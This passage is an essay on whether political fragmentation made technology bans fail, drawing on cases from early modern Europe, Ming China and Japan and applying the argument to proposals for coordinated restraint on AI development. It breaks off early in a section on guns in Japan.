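# Political fragmentation and the failure of technology bans, from early modern Europe to AI

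## What the claim says and what would show it true

Early modern Europe, from about 1500 to 1800, was divided into kingdoms, principalities and self-governing cities, and a technique outlawed in one was often legal in the next. In the 1670s Cologne banned the ribbon loom, which let one weaver make several ribbons at once. Weavers in Basel, farther up the Rhine, built one around 1670 from a Haarlem weaver's design, and the Historisches Museum Basel dates their lead over their French competitors from then.

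Historians and economists have built a general argument on cases like this one. Its best-known advocates are Eric Jones, an economic historian whose book *The European Miracle* appeared in 1981, and Joel Mokyr, who won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. They argue that Europe's political fragmentation made it self-defeating for any single ruler to suppress a new technology. A region is politically fragmented when it is divided among several polities (self-governing units such as city-states, kingdoms or empires), none of which can command the others. Jones called such a group of polities a state system if they last for centuries and keep trading, fighting and copying one another. The argument now also appears in debates over artificial intelligence (AI), as a reason to doubt that any one government could hold the technology back.

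### The argument in four steps

A technology ban is a rule by a public authority that forbids making, using or developing a technique. In European towns the demand for one often came from a guild, a chartered association of craftsmen with legal control over who could practise a trade and how. The argument that such bans fail in a divided region runs as follows:

1. A ban covers only the territory of the authority that issues it.
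2. People and capital can leave for a jurisdiction that treats them better, a move that social scientists call exit.
3. Rivals that adopt the technique gain revenue or military strength from it.
4. The authority therefore lifts the ban, or its subjects evade it, or it stays in force and ceases to matter.

A ban clearly has no force beyond the border. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr recalls that printers in Protestant Strasbourg and Leiden published books by Galileo in 1635 and 1638 in defiance of the Italian authorities. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors. In *How to Get Rich*, the geographer Jared Diamond extends the point from books to machines. He says that some princes refused printing or guns, and that printing disappeared from certain principalities for a while, but that Renaissance Europe had some 2,000 principalities and no single ruler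 over them all.

Exit is more open to question, because a technique is harder to move than a manuscript when much of it depends on the skill of particular workers. Rulers did act as if those workers might leave. The science writer Matt Ridley tells how Augustus the Strong, elector of Saxony, locked up the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger in case he took a supposed recipe for gold to another court. (Böttger had no such recipe, but he did work out how to make fine porcelain.) Britain passed laws to keep its artisans from emigrating but could not enforce them, Mokyr says in *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. Those laws banned exporting know-how rather than using it, but their failure suggests that skilled people could get out.

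A 2026 working paper, *Political Fragmentation and the Spatial Allocation of Human Capital*, argues, however, that Europe's many borders held back the migration of the most highly skilled. If that is right, fragmentation gave people somewhere to go but also made it harder to get there. This would weaken the exit step but not refute it, because a few people or a drawing can carry a technique across a border. Refugees from the Netherlands and France started Basel's ribbon trade in the early 1600s, decades before its weavers copied the Haarlem loom. No ban on looms had driven them out, but they were already in Basel with the right skills when the design arrived.

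The argument depends mostly on what rivals gain. A city that makes ribbons more cheaply takes customers from the city that forbids the machine, and a ruler who loses trade loses tax revenue and, in time, soldiers. Diamond uses the example of ocean-going exploration. Several patrons turned Columbus down before one paid, and once he had shown the way, eleven European countries joined in. For this to happen, the technique must bring a large enough gain, soon enough, for a ruler to feel the loss. Rivals must also hear of it, since polities that knew nothing of one another could each keep a ban in place. This is why Diamond speaks of competition between entities with free communication between them, and why Mokyr stresses Latin, the printing press and the postal service.

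The contrasting case is a unified empire, which rules most of its region and has no nearby rival of similar strength. Its subjects have no convenient place to flee to, and no neighbour grows rich on what it forbids. Diamond says, without citing sources, that one Chinese emperor's decision abolished clocks and that another imperial order stopped the development of powerful water-driven machinery. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021), an economist's review of the historian Walter Scheidel's book *Escape from Rome*, describes a better documented case. In the early fifteenth century the Ming court launched long-distance voyages at enormous expense, then shut them down when preferences at court changed. Scheidel calls this monopolistic decision making. Strictly, though, the court ended a government programme, which did not in itself forbid anyone to build ships.

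China did have enemies, above all the mounted archers of the steppe, and Koyama regards that threat as one reason the empire stayed united. But a ban on clocks gave those archers no military advantage, though a ban on guns might have. The claim is therefore that empires could suppress technology without immediate harm, even if harm came later. Mokyr's example of the later harm is the First Opium War of 1839–42, when British ships exposed a technological gap that had been widening for centuries.

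### The inference for AI

Restraint is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology when one could. The argument about AI starts from the observation that the world today resembles early modern Europe more than it resembles imperial China. If one state held back, its researchers and investors could go elsewhere, its rivals would gain the advantage, and it would come under pressure to abandon restraint. Restraint would therefore have to include every capable state, meaning every one that could itself develop the technology in the period under discussion. These states would need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. They would also have to prevent breakout, in which one party resumes the forbidden work openly or in secret. No empire has ever ruled the whole world, so the conclusion is that restraint on AI would take more coordination than any polity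 in history has achieved.

Mokyr comes close to making this claim. He ends the VoxEU column by remarking that technological progress, once in motion, "may be irresistible" in a world that is hardly nearer to unification than it was in 1600. In a 2025 interview, Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI*, he says that innovation will move from one place to another as long as the world is not a single entity. He was talking about cuts to American science budgets, which he thought would push the leading edge towards China and perhaps Europe. A budget cut is very different from a treaty, and he was not discussing restraint on AI.

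The difference matters because the European evidence is mostly about rulers who acted separately. Mokyr describes intellectuals who played off "divided and uncoordinated polities", and Koyama writes that conservative forces could not coordinate the suppression of new ideas. Such cases support the view that restraint needs coordination, but they are much weaker evidence on whether coordination would hold once achieved. Some commentators go straight to the stronger conclusion. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the technology and growth newsletter Faster, Please!, treats as absurd the premise of the AI 2040 scenario, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). That may prove a sound judgement of present-day diplomacy, but European cases such as Cologne's opposition to a loom cannot establish it.

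### Growth and bans are separate questions

Writers on this subject tend to conflate two claims, that fragmentation promoted economic growth and that it defeated bans. Most of the published evidence is about growth or something near it. Ridley reports almost universal agreement among historians that a disunited Europe was prone to innovation and liberty. In the conference slides *Divided into progress!*, Cabello (2026) argues that fragmentation spurred creativity between 1100 and 1900. Such a result does not show that fragmentation defeated bans, because it could hold whether every ban in Europe had collapsed within a year or no European ruler had ever issued one.

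Fragmentation could have raised growth by many routes, and Koyama describes several. Weak kings had to bargain with their nobles, which produced parliaments. Military rivalry pushed rulers to build effective states, and it also led Europeans to send men and ships overseas. None of these routes depends on a ban failing. Koyama has stressed fragmentation in his own research, yet he concedes that scholars do not know "how much it mattered", or where it was critical and where it was one cause among many. Until someone separates the effects of the different routes, evidence about growth gives the claim about bans only indirect support, because failed bans are just one plausible way in which a divided Europe could have grown richer.

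Fragmentation can also defeat bans without producing a take-off like Europe's. India, the Middle East and Africa were fragmented for long periods without one, as Mokyr admits. Diamond concludes from India that an intermediate degree of fragmentation is best for innovation. One likely reason is that too much fragmentation leaves markets too small to make an invention worth producing. Matthew Boulton wrote to James Watt in 1769 that Watt's steam engine was not worth manufacturing for only three counties, but was well worth making for all the world. There is no obvious reason to expect an intermediate degree to be best for defeating bans, since each additional border gives a forbidden technique one more refuge, even if the markets behind those borders are too small to make anybody rich.

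Evidence on censorship is more relevant than evidence on growth because it at least involves a prohibition. In *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr argues that fragmentation made it almost impossible for rulers and organised religion to suppress heterodox ideas, and he assembles a sample of creative people to measure how much they moved about. Still, a loom is harder to relocate than a philosopher, who needs little more than a printer and a patron in his new town. The loom needs yarn, trained workers and buyers, and the neighbours can see it in use.

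### Three meanings of failure

People who say a ban failed may mean that workers in the territory used the technique despite the ban, that the authority repealed it, or that the technique spread elsewhere while the ban held at home. The same ban can fail in one sense and succeed in the others, so a bare count of "failed bans" is of little use.

Which sense matters depends on what the ban was for. Guild masters who wanted to keep their local customers could be content with a ban that held in their own city, whatever happened in Basel, at least until cheaper ribbons reached their market. Mokyr (2023), in *Is Technology Our Enemy?*, distinguishes local harms from planetary ones. Asbestos and leaded petrol did their damage where people used them, so a state or city could deal with it alone. Chlorofluorocarbons, the spray-can gases that thin the ozone layer, did damage far beyond the places that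 used them. When a technique causes planetary harm, its spread abroad defeats the purpose of a ban even if everyone at home obeys it.

Mokyr lists AI among the inventions whose side effects nobody can yet estimate, and he proposes more technology and better institutions rather than a halt. Someone who wants a halt because they fear a disaster that would cross borders has to count a ban as a failure if AI spreads elsewhere, but someone worried about AI in local schools or courts does not.

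How long a ban lasted also makes it harder to judge whether it failed. If a town council repeals a ban after eighty years, the ban has failed in one sense, but it has also kept a machine out for two or three generations of craftsmen, which may be all that the people who passed it wanted.

### What evidence would count

The most direct support for the claim would be bans that ended because of a rival. A repeal that follows a neighbour's success may have had other causes, so historians would need evidence such as a petition from merchants who had lost their trade to the next city, or a decree explicitly justified by the neighbour's success.

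Bans that ended for domestic reasons would be evidence against the claim, or would at least suggest that rivalry mattered less. The economists Desmet and Parente ask why successful resistance by guilds ended sometime in the eighteenth century and not earlier. They report a general consensus, especially among economic historians, that links the guilds' decline to a change in society's understanding. Political fragmentation alone cannot explain the timing, because Europe had already been divided into many polities for more than a thousand years. An advocate of the claim could reasonably reply that competition between those polities had grown fiercer, but would then have to show what made it fiercer.

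Some bans lasted for generations while rivals openly used the technique. Each would be a case where the penalty was too small to make the ruler lift the ban, or where the ruler chose to accept the penalty. These cases are probably under-counted, because a technique that a ban ended early left little evidence, and historians went back to look for bans on techniques that had survived them and become famous.

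Finally, some imperial bans may have failed too. If officials in a unified empire found their decrees as hard to enforce as town councils did, then weak enforcement explains much of the European record and fragmentation adds little. Testing this requires comparing bans in both settings, as well as proof that the bans existed. Diamond attributes the loss of China's clocks to an emperor's decision. Mokyr, speaking to Cowen about what may well be the same loss, says that the sophisticated clocks of the eleventh century disappeared but mentions no decree. Techniques can also die of neglect, so the loss of the clocks is evidence about bans only if there was an order and some sign that officials enforced it.

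## Technology bans in early modern Europe and how they ended

### The gig mill and the Nuremberg lathe

In 1551 the English Parliament outlawed the gig mill, a labour-saving machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth by running the cloth against a roller set with teasels, the prickly heads of a thistle-like plant. The finishers who did this by hand had fiercely resisted the machine since it appeared earlier in the century, according to Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*. By his account, the authorities enforced the ban until the closing decades of the eighteenth century, and it remained law until Parliament repealed it in 1809, after 258 years in which England fought and traded with its neighbours.

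The English ban on gig mills is one of the most awkward European cases for the claim that rivalry defeats local bans. How awkward it is depends on whether French or Dutch clothmakers used the machines while the ban was in force, which Mokyr does not discuss. If they did, the ban survived real foreign pressure. Otherwise, England was giving nothing up to a rival, and the ban could last as long as the finishers had support in Parliament. The evidence of enforcement is also thin. Mokyr gives it in a footnote, without a count of prosecutions, and mentions traces of the machine in the seventeenth century under the name "mozing mill". The new name suggests that some clothiers were getting round the law.

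The repeal came out of domestic politics. British governments of the late eighteenth century increasingly disapproved of old laws of this kind, and Parliament gave way after intense lobbying by both sides. Competition also played a part, but it came from within the kingdom. Mokyr says that the cloth industry lost out and declined in the West of England, where workers were well organised against the machine. The regions that overtook it had the same king and Parliament, so resistance could harm a district's industry without any foreign competition.

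Ten years after the English law, the council of Nuremberg, a self-governing city in southern Germany, restricted sales of a new lathe. A local coppersmith had improved the slide rest, the carriage that holds the cutting tool so that the turner does not have to. The guild of red-metal turners, who shaped copper and its alloys, pressed the council to act. The council made the inventor promise not to sell the lathe to anyone outside his own craft, and later threatened to imprison anyone who sold one. Coppersmiths could presumably go on using the lathe, since the order covered only sales. Mokyr does not say how long the order held or whether craftsmen in other cities copied the lathe.

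### The ribbon loom and Basel

The ribbon loom is a better test, because several governments restricted it while others allowed it. Pfister (2008), in *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, uses the loom to examine the common belief that guilds held technology back. He accepts that guilds opposed technical change in specific circumstances, but thinks historians generalise too easily from such cases and should look at the decisions of individual guilds. The loom's history supports his view, since responses to it differed between cities and sometimes between trades within a city.

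Weavers in the Netherlands knew the ribbon loom from the beginning of the seventeenth century. The historian Susanna Burghartz writes in *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, a history of Basel from 1670 to 1810, that the Dutch authorities strictly limited its use and banned its export. The export ban failed in early 1667, when Emanuel Hoffmann, a young man from Basel who had been staying with relatives in Amsterdam, came home with a loom smuggled out of Haarlem. One person could weave up to sixteen ribbons at a time on it. Basel's historical museum dates the city's first ribbon loom a little later, to around 1670.

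Besides smuggling the machine into Basel, Hoffmann needed a way around the city's guilds, which had helped block a silk venture before. In the late sixteenth century, rich Protestant migrants from Flanders and northern Italy had tried to set up silk works there with as many as two thousand workers. The plan failed because the guilds feared for their privileges and opposed it, and the clergy would not allow the newcomers services in French. After 1600 the city's merchants got around the guilds by giving out work to country people, first across the border in the lands of the bishop of Basel and later in villages near the city.

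This time the city council allowed the machine. By 1670 twenty-two of the new looms were at work, and that year the guild weavers of silk ribbon brought a complaint against the merchants who owned them. The weavers said they could not compete, and warned that the German lands regarded machine-made ribbon as shoddy and might shut out everything from Basel, a fear that proved well founded.

Burghartz gives several reasons why the council sided with the merchants. The merchants had recently acquired their own body, the Directorium der Kaufmannschaft, which advised the council on trade. France was expanding towards the Rhine and obstructing Basel's trade in Paris fashions, so the merchants wanted something of their own to sell. They also offered to pay a new export tax on whatever the looms produced, and this offer weighed heavily with the council. On this account, Basel adopted the loom because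 it hoped to take a market, not because a neighbour was already getting rich on it, and the merchants who stood to gain were organised and had influence with the government.

Basel's decision hurt the cities that had kept the loom out. In the 1680s Basel became the leading supplier of silk ribbon to the German lands. By the end of the century, Basel and Krefeld, a small town on the lower Rhine, were displacing the Italian cities that had led the mass trade in ribbons. Coventry, in England, began to do the same somewhat later.

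Cologne banned the loom in the 1670s and lost its leading place in German silk to Krefeld, a short way downriver, in the late seventeenth century. Comparing the two cities may not isolate the ban's effect, because Cologne's decline may have begun much earlier. According to the online collection German History in Documents and Images, Cologne led only until the middle of the sixteenth century and then gradually declined, which would put the start of the decline more than a hundred years before the ban. The ban may have hastened the decline, but the shrinking silk trade also gave the city more reason to protect its remaining weavers.

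Basel's support for new methods was also inconsistent. When a merchant wanted to organise stocking knitting outside the guild, the council let him do so on condition that he sold only wholesale and at fairs such as Zurzach, Strasbourg and Frankfurt. This left local customers to the guild knitters and the export trade to the merchant.

The guild won outright in silk dyeing. Ribbon manufacturers complained for decades that Basel's dyers could not produce fashionable colours such as ponceau, a deep red, and they sent yarn to be dyed in Zurich, Bern, northern Italy and even Holland. In 1745 the council nevertheless forbade the manufacturers to dye for themselves, and the prohibition lasted. It limited who could practise the trade but did not outlaw any technique, so it was not strictly a technology ban. Zurich's better dyers may have made the guild's monopoly bearable, because a manufacturer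 who needed a good red could have yarn dyed there. The usual argument predicts the opposite, that such competition should have forced Basel to open the trade. Burghartz finds no complaints from the second half of the century, by which time the dyers had adapted better to what the manufacturers wanted.

### Why the emperor's ban did not bind everyone

The weavers' warning about the German market came true in 1685, when the emperor banned goods made on ribbon looms from sale in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of several hundred mostly German territories under an elected emperor. In 1719 the braid and ribbon makers of Augsburg obtained a renewal of the ban. They were probably defending a trade already in difficulty, since the index of Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800*, which contains Pfister's chapter, has an entry for the "decline" of Augsburg's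 ribbon weavers.

As Burghartz describes them, the first measure banned the sale of the ribbon and the second banned its import. The emperor could do little more against Basel because it belonged to the Swiss Confederation, which the Peace of Westphalia had released from the Empire's jurisdiction in 1648. Imperial officials could not enter Basel's workshops to destroy the looms, so they could only try to stop the ribbon at the border or at market stalls.

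That threat frightened the city. In 1719 the merchants' directorate predicted that several thousand people in Basel and its countryside would starve, along with the poor of Zurich, Bern and Lucerne who spun yarn for the ribbon makers. The directorate had reason to exaggerate, but the city took the danger seriously enough to send diplomats to the imperial court in Vienna. They achieved little there, and the emperor's prohibition stood. Basel then reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt, where the prohibition mattered most, and secured its merchants' access to the fair they depended on. Frankfurt was itself a city of the Empire, and its fair relied on visiting traders.

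Inside the Empire, the emperor also had almost no officials of his own to enforce economic law. An imperial ordinance of 1731, which tried to discipline the guilds and their journeymen, relied on the Imperial Circles, regional groupings of territories, to carry out parts of it. German History in Documents and Images' *Imperial Trade Ordinance* explains that the Circles had no means of enforcement. The work fell to the separate territorial states, which went about it cautiously. An imperial order against looms depended on the same states, so a prince who wanted machine-made ribbon, or the tax on it, could leave the order unenforced.

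Frederick II of Prussia, one of the most powerful princes, went further. On 18 July 1749 he gave the guild ribbon makers in all his lands, inside and outside the Empire, permission to set up looms of the kind used in Switzerland. In the edict he explained that weaving on the old looms was slow and that the wages of the many weavers it required ate up the profit. Machine-made Swiss and Dutch ribbon was far cheaper, he said, so dealers were bringing large quantities of it into Prussia and his own weavers could not compete. He added that he saw no sense in giving up a useful tool because the regulations of foreign states held it to be contrary to guild custom.

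This supports the argument about rivalry, because the ruler lifted a restriction and gave his neighbours' success as the reason. But the pressure worked slowly, since he acted sixty-four years after the first imperial prohibition and eighty-two years after Hoffmann's return to Basel.

The edict suggests why the old rule had lasted so long. Frederick ordered that masters, journeymen and apprentices who worked on the machines be treated as full members of their craft, and he threatened to fine anyone who reproached them for it. He also barred masters from turning away travelling journeymen from abroad solely because they refused to work on the machines. These clauses make sense only if ribbon makers regarded work on the loom as disreputable. A young weaver who expected to look for work in other towns had to care what guilds there thought of him. The guilds had no common government, but their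 shared customs and labour market let them extend a prohibition across territories under different rulers.

### Printed cottons in France and Britain

In 1686 France banned both importing printed cottons from India and printing cottons at home. The ban lasted until 1759, considerably longer than in any other European country (Crosby 2015). Historians have usually described it as protection for the established cloth industries, which were losing customers to these light, colourful, washable fabrics. In his doctoral thesis, Crosby disputes that the crown kept up such a policy steadily for seventy-three years.

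Other countries also restricted the cloth, but French printers could still find work abroad, and many left. *Printed Cotton Bans* (2015), a blog post, says they went to England, Sweden and Switzerland. Burghartz describes printers and dealers moving to Geneva and western Switzerland, where they opened workshops that divided the work among designers, engravers, printers, dyers and washers. From the 1720s cotton printing also became a growing industry in Basel, alongside ribbons and stockings.

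The cotton ban was not the only reason the printers left France. Many of them were Protestants, and in 1685 Louis XIV had revoked the Edict of Nantes, which gave French Protestants (Huguenots) the right to worship. These printers already had a reason to leave when the government outlawed their trade. The episode shows that skilled workers could take a technique to another state, but not that a technology ban alone would have made them leave.

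Other printers stayed in the kingdom and moved to Alsace or Marseille, where the ban did not apply, or to rural areas that the law did not reach. Penalties for people caught with the cloth included confiscation, fines and imprisonment, and in 1717 the government added a possible life sentence in the galleys. People were probably still disobeying the ban, since the government added this penalty thirty-one years after it began. French consumers evidently kept some access to printed cotton, but the French printing industry was, by the blog's account, largely crippled while producers in neighbouring countries were learning the trade.

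Reformers in the royal administration campaigned against the ban in the 1750s. They argued that people wore the cottons anyway and that smugglers and foreign printers took the profit. Foreign competition and evasion therefore contributed to the repeal, but only as arguments in a domestic debate and only after two generations.

Britain's ban was milder. Parliament stopped imports of printed Indian cottons for home use in 1701, and in 1721, at the request of wool and silk weavers, it forbade people to wear or use most printed cottons. Printers could still work for export, so the technique survived in Britain. By 1774 the new cotton industry had grown strong enough to outweigh the older wool and silk industries, and Parliament repealed the law after a petition from Richard Arkwright, whose spinning machines had made it practical to weave all-cotton cloth in England.

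### Britain's bans on exporting know-how

Britain made it a crime in 1719 to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad, and a series of acts from 1774 onwards prohibited the export of textile machinery. Like the Dutch export ban on the ribbon loom, these laws were meant to deny rivals a technique that the government wanted used at home.

The failure of these laws bears on exit, the second step of the argument about fragmentation. Samuel Slater's career fits Mokyr's judgement that Britain could not enforce its law on artisans. Slater had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill before he sailed for America in 1789, where he helped to build water-powered spinning machinery in Rhode Island, largely from memory. Parliament did not repeal the law on artisans until 1824, 35 years after he left. It kept the restrictions on machinery until 1843, by which time British machine makers wanted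 the foreign customers for themselves.

### The Basel press

Basel had grown rich on a smuggled loom a century earlier, but in 1772 its master printers used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier printing press with metal parts. Mokyr does not say how or when the restraint ended.

Mokyr treats this as one example of a much larger pattern. When printing arrived in the 1460s, guilds of scribes resisted it and soon lost. The printers' guilds that formed later were far more powerful, and Mokyr argues that they froze printing technology until the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, printing technology stood still for some three centuries across hundreds of towns that no single ruler governed, even though each town could see what the others produced.

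One possible explanation is that a town loses business by banning a technology only if some rival town allows it. Master printers in Basel, Paris and Leipzig all owned wooden presses and had the same reason to oppose a better one. As long as each town's guild independently blocked better presses, no town lost business to another. Guilds could not block the ribbon loom everywhere in this way because Basel had merchants outside the weavers' guild and a council willing to listen to them. Another possibility is that printers could not afford to build a much better press before iron became cheap, in which case the guilds were blocking very little.

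### How often guilds blocked a technique

Individual cases don't show how common such bans were, and historians of the guilds disagree sharply about it. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie assembled the largest body of evidence, 17,384 observations from 23 European societies over nine centuries, for her book *The European Guilds* (2019). In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, she concludes that guilds often blocked innovations that threatened the status quo. When guild assemblies did discuss a new technique, she says, they more often debated why to oppose it than how to adopt it.

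Ogilvie's qualitative data in *The European Guilds* cannot reliably show what share of new techniques guilds managed to stop. In a review of the book, de Vries (2019) counts 706 observations about guilds and innovation, about 4 per cent of the total. He points out that the database as a whole mixes records of events with rules and with the claims of interested parties. A guild ordinance against a machine is evidence that masters wanted to keep it out, but not that the council enforced the rule, or even that anyone in town had such a machine. Ogilvie herself makes the modest claim that her qualitative data, used with care, can give a sense of what was usual in different places and periods.

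S. R. Epstein took the opposite view, arguing that guilds existed mainly to make apprenticeship work and that they helped new techniques spread because trained journeymen moved from town to town. He also raised an objection about timing in a working paper, noting that the eighteenth-century surge of invention took place under institutions not very different from those of 1300. If guilds had been strong enough to hold technical change near zero for five hundred years, it is hard to see why they lost that strength just then.

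On the journeymen, Ogilvie answers that new techniques spread quickly in Renaissance Italy, the Dutch Republic and eighteenth-century England, where guilds did not make journeymen travel, while Germany and Austria, where they did, remained technologically stagnant. The comparison is telling, but countries with strong guilds also suffered devastating wars and heavy taxes, among other troubles, so the guilds may not have caused their slow progress. Ogilvie acknowledges this problem in a related context. Pfister likewise objects that arguments linking the abolition of guilds to the rise of industry risk an ecological fallacy, inferring how individual guilds behaved from totals for whole countries.

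Both sides' positions pose a problem for the argument that fragmentation undermined bans. If Epstein was right, guilds blocked relatively little, so there were few bans for fragmentation to undermine. If Ogilvie is right, there were many bans and they were effective. People bought exemptions from guild rules or migrated to escape them, and guilds hired spies and went to court to uphold them, which nobody would have paid for if the rules had no effect. By her measure, guilds were strongest in the German, Nordic and Iberian lands, and Germany was also among the most politically fragmented parts of Europe. A machine banned in one German town could be used in many other places, but the town itself could keep it out for generations.

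Much of the escape from guilds that Ogilvie describes took place within a single state rather than across a border. After about 1500, European industries gradually moved from towns to the countryside, partly to get away from the guilds. Merchants could do this within one kingdom as long as guild law stopped at the city limits. Basel merchants in the early 1600s escaped both ways, since some of their weavers lived under the bishop's rule and others under the city's. A large empire would also have let merchants escape to the countryside if its guilds had no power in the villages.

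Rivalry plays a modest part in her account of why guilds disappeared. In Flanders, the Netherlands and England, she cites as causes parliaments that limited how rulers raised money, better financial markets, a more varied society and towns that competed instead of colluding. Over the same period, the rulers of France, Spain, Austria and the German territories grew more dependent on guilds for revenue and enforced their privileges more strictly. Frequent wars with their neighbours made these states need money, and a guild could supply it immediately, whereas a new machine might pay off only years later.

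### What ended the bans

The bans can be grouped by the main reason each ended, though several ended for more than one. The laws on exporting know-how are classed as evaded, even though Parliament later repealed them.

| Main cause | Ban | Dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign competition | Ribbon loom, Prussia | Lifted 1749 | Frederick II allowed it because Swiss and Dutch ribbon undersold his weavers |
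| Domestic politics | Gig mill, England | 1551–1809 | Parliament repealed the law after lobbying by both sides |
| Domestic politics | Printed cottons, France | 1686–1759 | Reformers won repeal after decades of smuggling |
| Domestic politics | Printed cottons, Britain | 1721–1774 | Parliament relented for a new cotton industry |
| Evasion | Export of the ribbon loom, Netherlands | From the 1600s; broken 1667 | Hoffmann smuggled a loom to Basel |
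| Evasion | Sale of machine-made ribbon, Holy Roman Empire | 1685, renewed 1719 | Basel secured access to the Frankfurt fair |
| Evasion | Emigration of artisans and export of machinery, Britain | 1719–1824 and 1774–1843 | Artisans took their skills abroad |
| Unknown | Sale of the improved lathe, Nuremberg | 1561 | No end recorded by Mokyr |
| Unknown | Ribbon loom, Cologne | 1670s | End not established |
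| Unknown | Metal press, Basel | 1772 | No end recorded by Mokyr |

Foreign competition was clearly the main cause in only one of the ten cases, but borders also mattered in others. All three cases of evasion depended on a foreign jurisdiction that would receive the machine, make the ribbon or employ the artisan, and the French reformers cited foreign competition as one of their arguments. On a generous reading, political fragmentation helped to end five of the ten bans. Of these five, two were bans on exporting know-how, two applied wholly or partly to a product, and only the Prussian ban simply restricted the use of a technique at home.

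These proportions would probably change a good deal with a different list. Mokyr chose the gig mill, the lathe and the Basel press to illustrate successful resistance, so his examples lean towards bans that held. The ribbon loom is well documented partly because Basel profited so much from it, which tilts the list towards bans that failed. Other bans are missing because they left little evidence, especially those that succeeded completely. Bans that everyone ignored from the start might have left just as little.

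Researchers could make a fairer count by listing the techniques that appeared in some European town before 1800, then checking how each neighbouring town treated them. Ogilvie's 706 observations might supply some of the entries, but researchers would still have to establish, town by town, whether officials enforced a ban and whether the technique was in use across the border.

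## Technology bans in unified empires and in Tokugawa Japan

English cloth finishers kept the gig mill illegal for 258 years in a Europe full of rival states. If fragmentation undermined bans, rulers without nearby rivals should have kept theirs in place even longer and with less effort. Writers who make this argument usually cite Ming China, which stopped its great ocean voyages, Tokugawa Japan, which allegedly gave up guns, and the Ottoman Empire, whose sultans allegedly outlawed the printing press. Specialists now describe all three cases differently.

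### The end of the treasure fleets

Between 1405 and 1433 the eunuch admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions from China into the Indian Ocean. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Zheng He's Voyages* puts the first fleet at 317 ships and the crews of each expedition at 20,000 to 32,000 men. In the familiar account, which Diamond popularized, the court then abandoned seafaring, and because China had only one government, that one decision was enough to end its lead in ocean-going ships.

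Ending the voyages took more than one decision. The Yongle emperor, who launched them, was also building a new capital at Beijing, rebuilding the Grand Canal and fighting the Mongols. He paid for the fleets out of treasuries he shared with the civil service, but he put eunuchs in charge of the ships and the goods they brought home. Officials had to find the money and saw very little of the return. In 1421 lightning burned down three new palace halls. The emperor took this as a warning from Heaven and asked for criticism, and officials responded by criticizing the voyages.

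The Yongle emperor suspended Zheng He's voyages, jailed some of their critics and sent Zheng He out again in 1424. His son cancelled the voyages later that year. Yongle's grandson revived them in 1430, after the minister who had opposed them most strongly died. When the grandson died in 1435, officials governing for an eight-year-old emperor broke up the ocean-going ships or converted them into boats that could not sail the deep sea.

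The policy had changed direction five times in fourteen years. Scheidel's point about monopolistic decision making still holds, though in a weaker form. Whoever controlled the court controlled the only fleet, and the losing side could not take its ships to another ruler, the way Columbus later took his plan from patron to patron. But the officials of 1435 did not need to outlaw a technique, because the government already owned the ships.

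### Private ships and the Ming coast

Ming China did ban some techniques, but the bans applied to private shipping and began before Zheng He was born or while he was a boy. The dynasty's founder, the Hongwu emperor, declared in December 1371 that "not a single plank is allowed out to sea", according to *Isolation Neglect and Decay* (2019). He was worried about Japanese pirates and coastal rebels, and he left tribute missions as the only legal foreign trade. He also banned ocean-going vessels with more than three masts, on pain of death, according to National Geographic's *China's greatest naval explorer sailed his treasure fleets* (2018). The Tianshun emperor, who reigned from 1457 to 1464, forbade people in two coastal regions to build ocean-going ships privately and threatened to send offenders' families to military service on the frontier.

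The rules on masts and shipbuilding were technology bans in the strict sense. The Tianshun emperor issued his rule about ninety years after the Ming founder had closed the sea, which suggests that people were still building seagoing ships.

Coastal officials often had little interest in enforcing the sailing ban. In 1431, during Zheng He's last voyage, Zhejiang's provincial administration proposed loosening it. Merchants who cooperated with the coastal patrols could keep trading, according to *The Golden Age of the Wakō*, a web essay on the pirates of the period. The Jiajing emperor closed the entire coastline in 1525, but the authorities did not crack down in earnest until 1550, when they destroyed some 1,200 boats. Pirate attacks then rose from about one a year to about thirty, according to a summary by the Independent Institute, an American think tank.

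In *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, Kung and Ma (2014) tested whether the crackdown on trade itself caused the piracy. They expected it to hurt most where people had the most trade to lose, which they measured by a prefecture's suitability for making silk. Between 1550 and 1567, the rise in attacks was 1.3 times greater in the silk prefectures. A preference for robbing rich districts would not easily explain this, because those districts were presumably also rich before 1550, when attacks were rare. *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates* adds a second cause, a shortage of money in circulation, which silver from Japan could have relieved if trade had been legal.

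The crackdown ruined merchants such as Wang Zhi, who had traded salt along the southern coast. He turned to piracy and eventually led a syndicate rumoured to have a hundred thousand men. He ran it largely from islands off western Japan, where local lords protected him. Although the Ming empire had no neighbour of similar strength, smugglers could still operate from harbours that the emperor's officials could not enter.

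In 1567 the court partly lifted the ban, licensing private merchants to sail from a single port in Fujian province but keeping trade with Japan illegal. Many of the pirates became merchants again. Historians have usually described the change as a surrender to the people of the coast. Lim (2013), in *From Haijin to Kaihai*, argues that the Jiajing emperor's court had been working towards it step by step to end the pirate crisis. On either account, the pressure came from the empire's own subjects rather than from a rival state growing rich on Chinese trade.

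The closure of the sea had lasted 196 years by then, though officials enforced it loosely for most of that time. Parliament's ban on the gig mill lasted longer. When the Ming government tried to enforce its policy, harm followed within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a unified empire could suppress an activity without immediate harm. The limits on masts and shipbuilding may still have set back Chinese ship design, but a count of pirate raids cannot show whether they did.

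### Guns in Japan before and after unification

According to a Japanese chronicle of 1606, guns reached the island of Tanegashima in 1543 on a ship that also carried a Chinese scholar called Wufeng. Many historians think he was Wang Zhi. Japan was then in the middle of a century of civil war among regional lords, and the lord of Tanegashima had the weapon copied. Within two years, smiths in three other places were making it.

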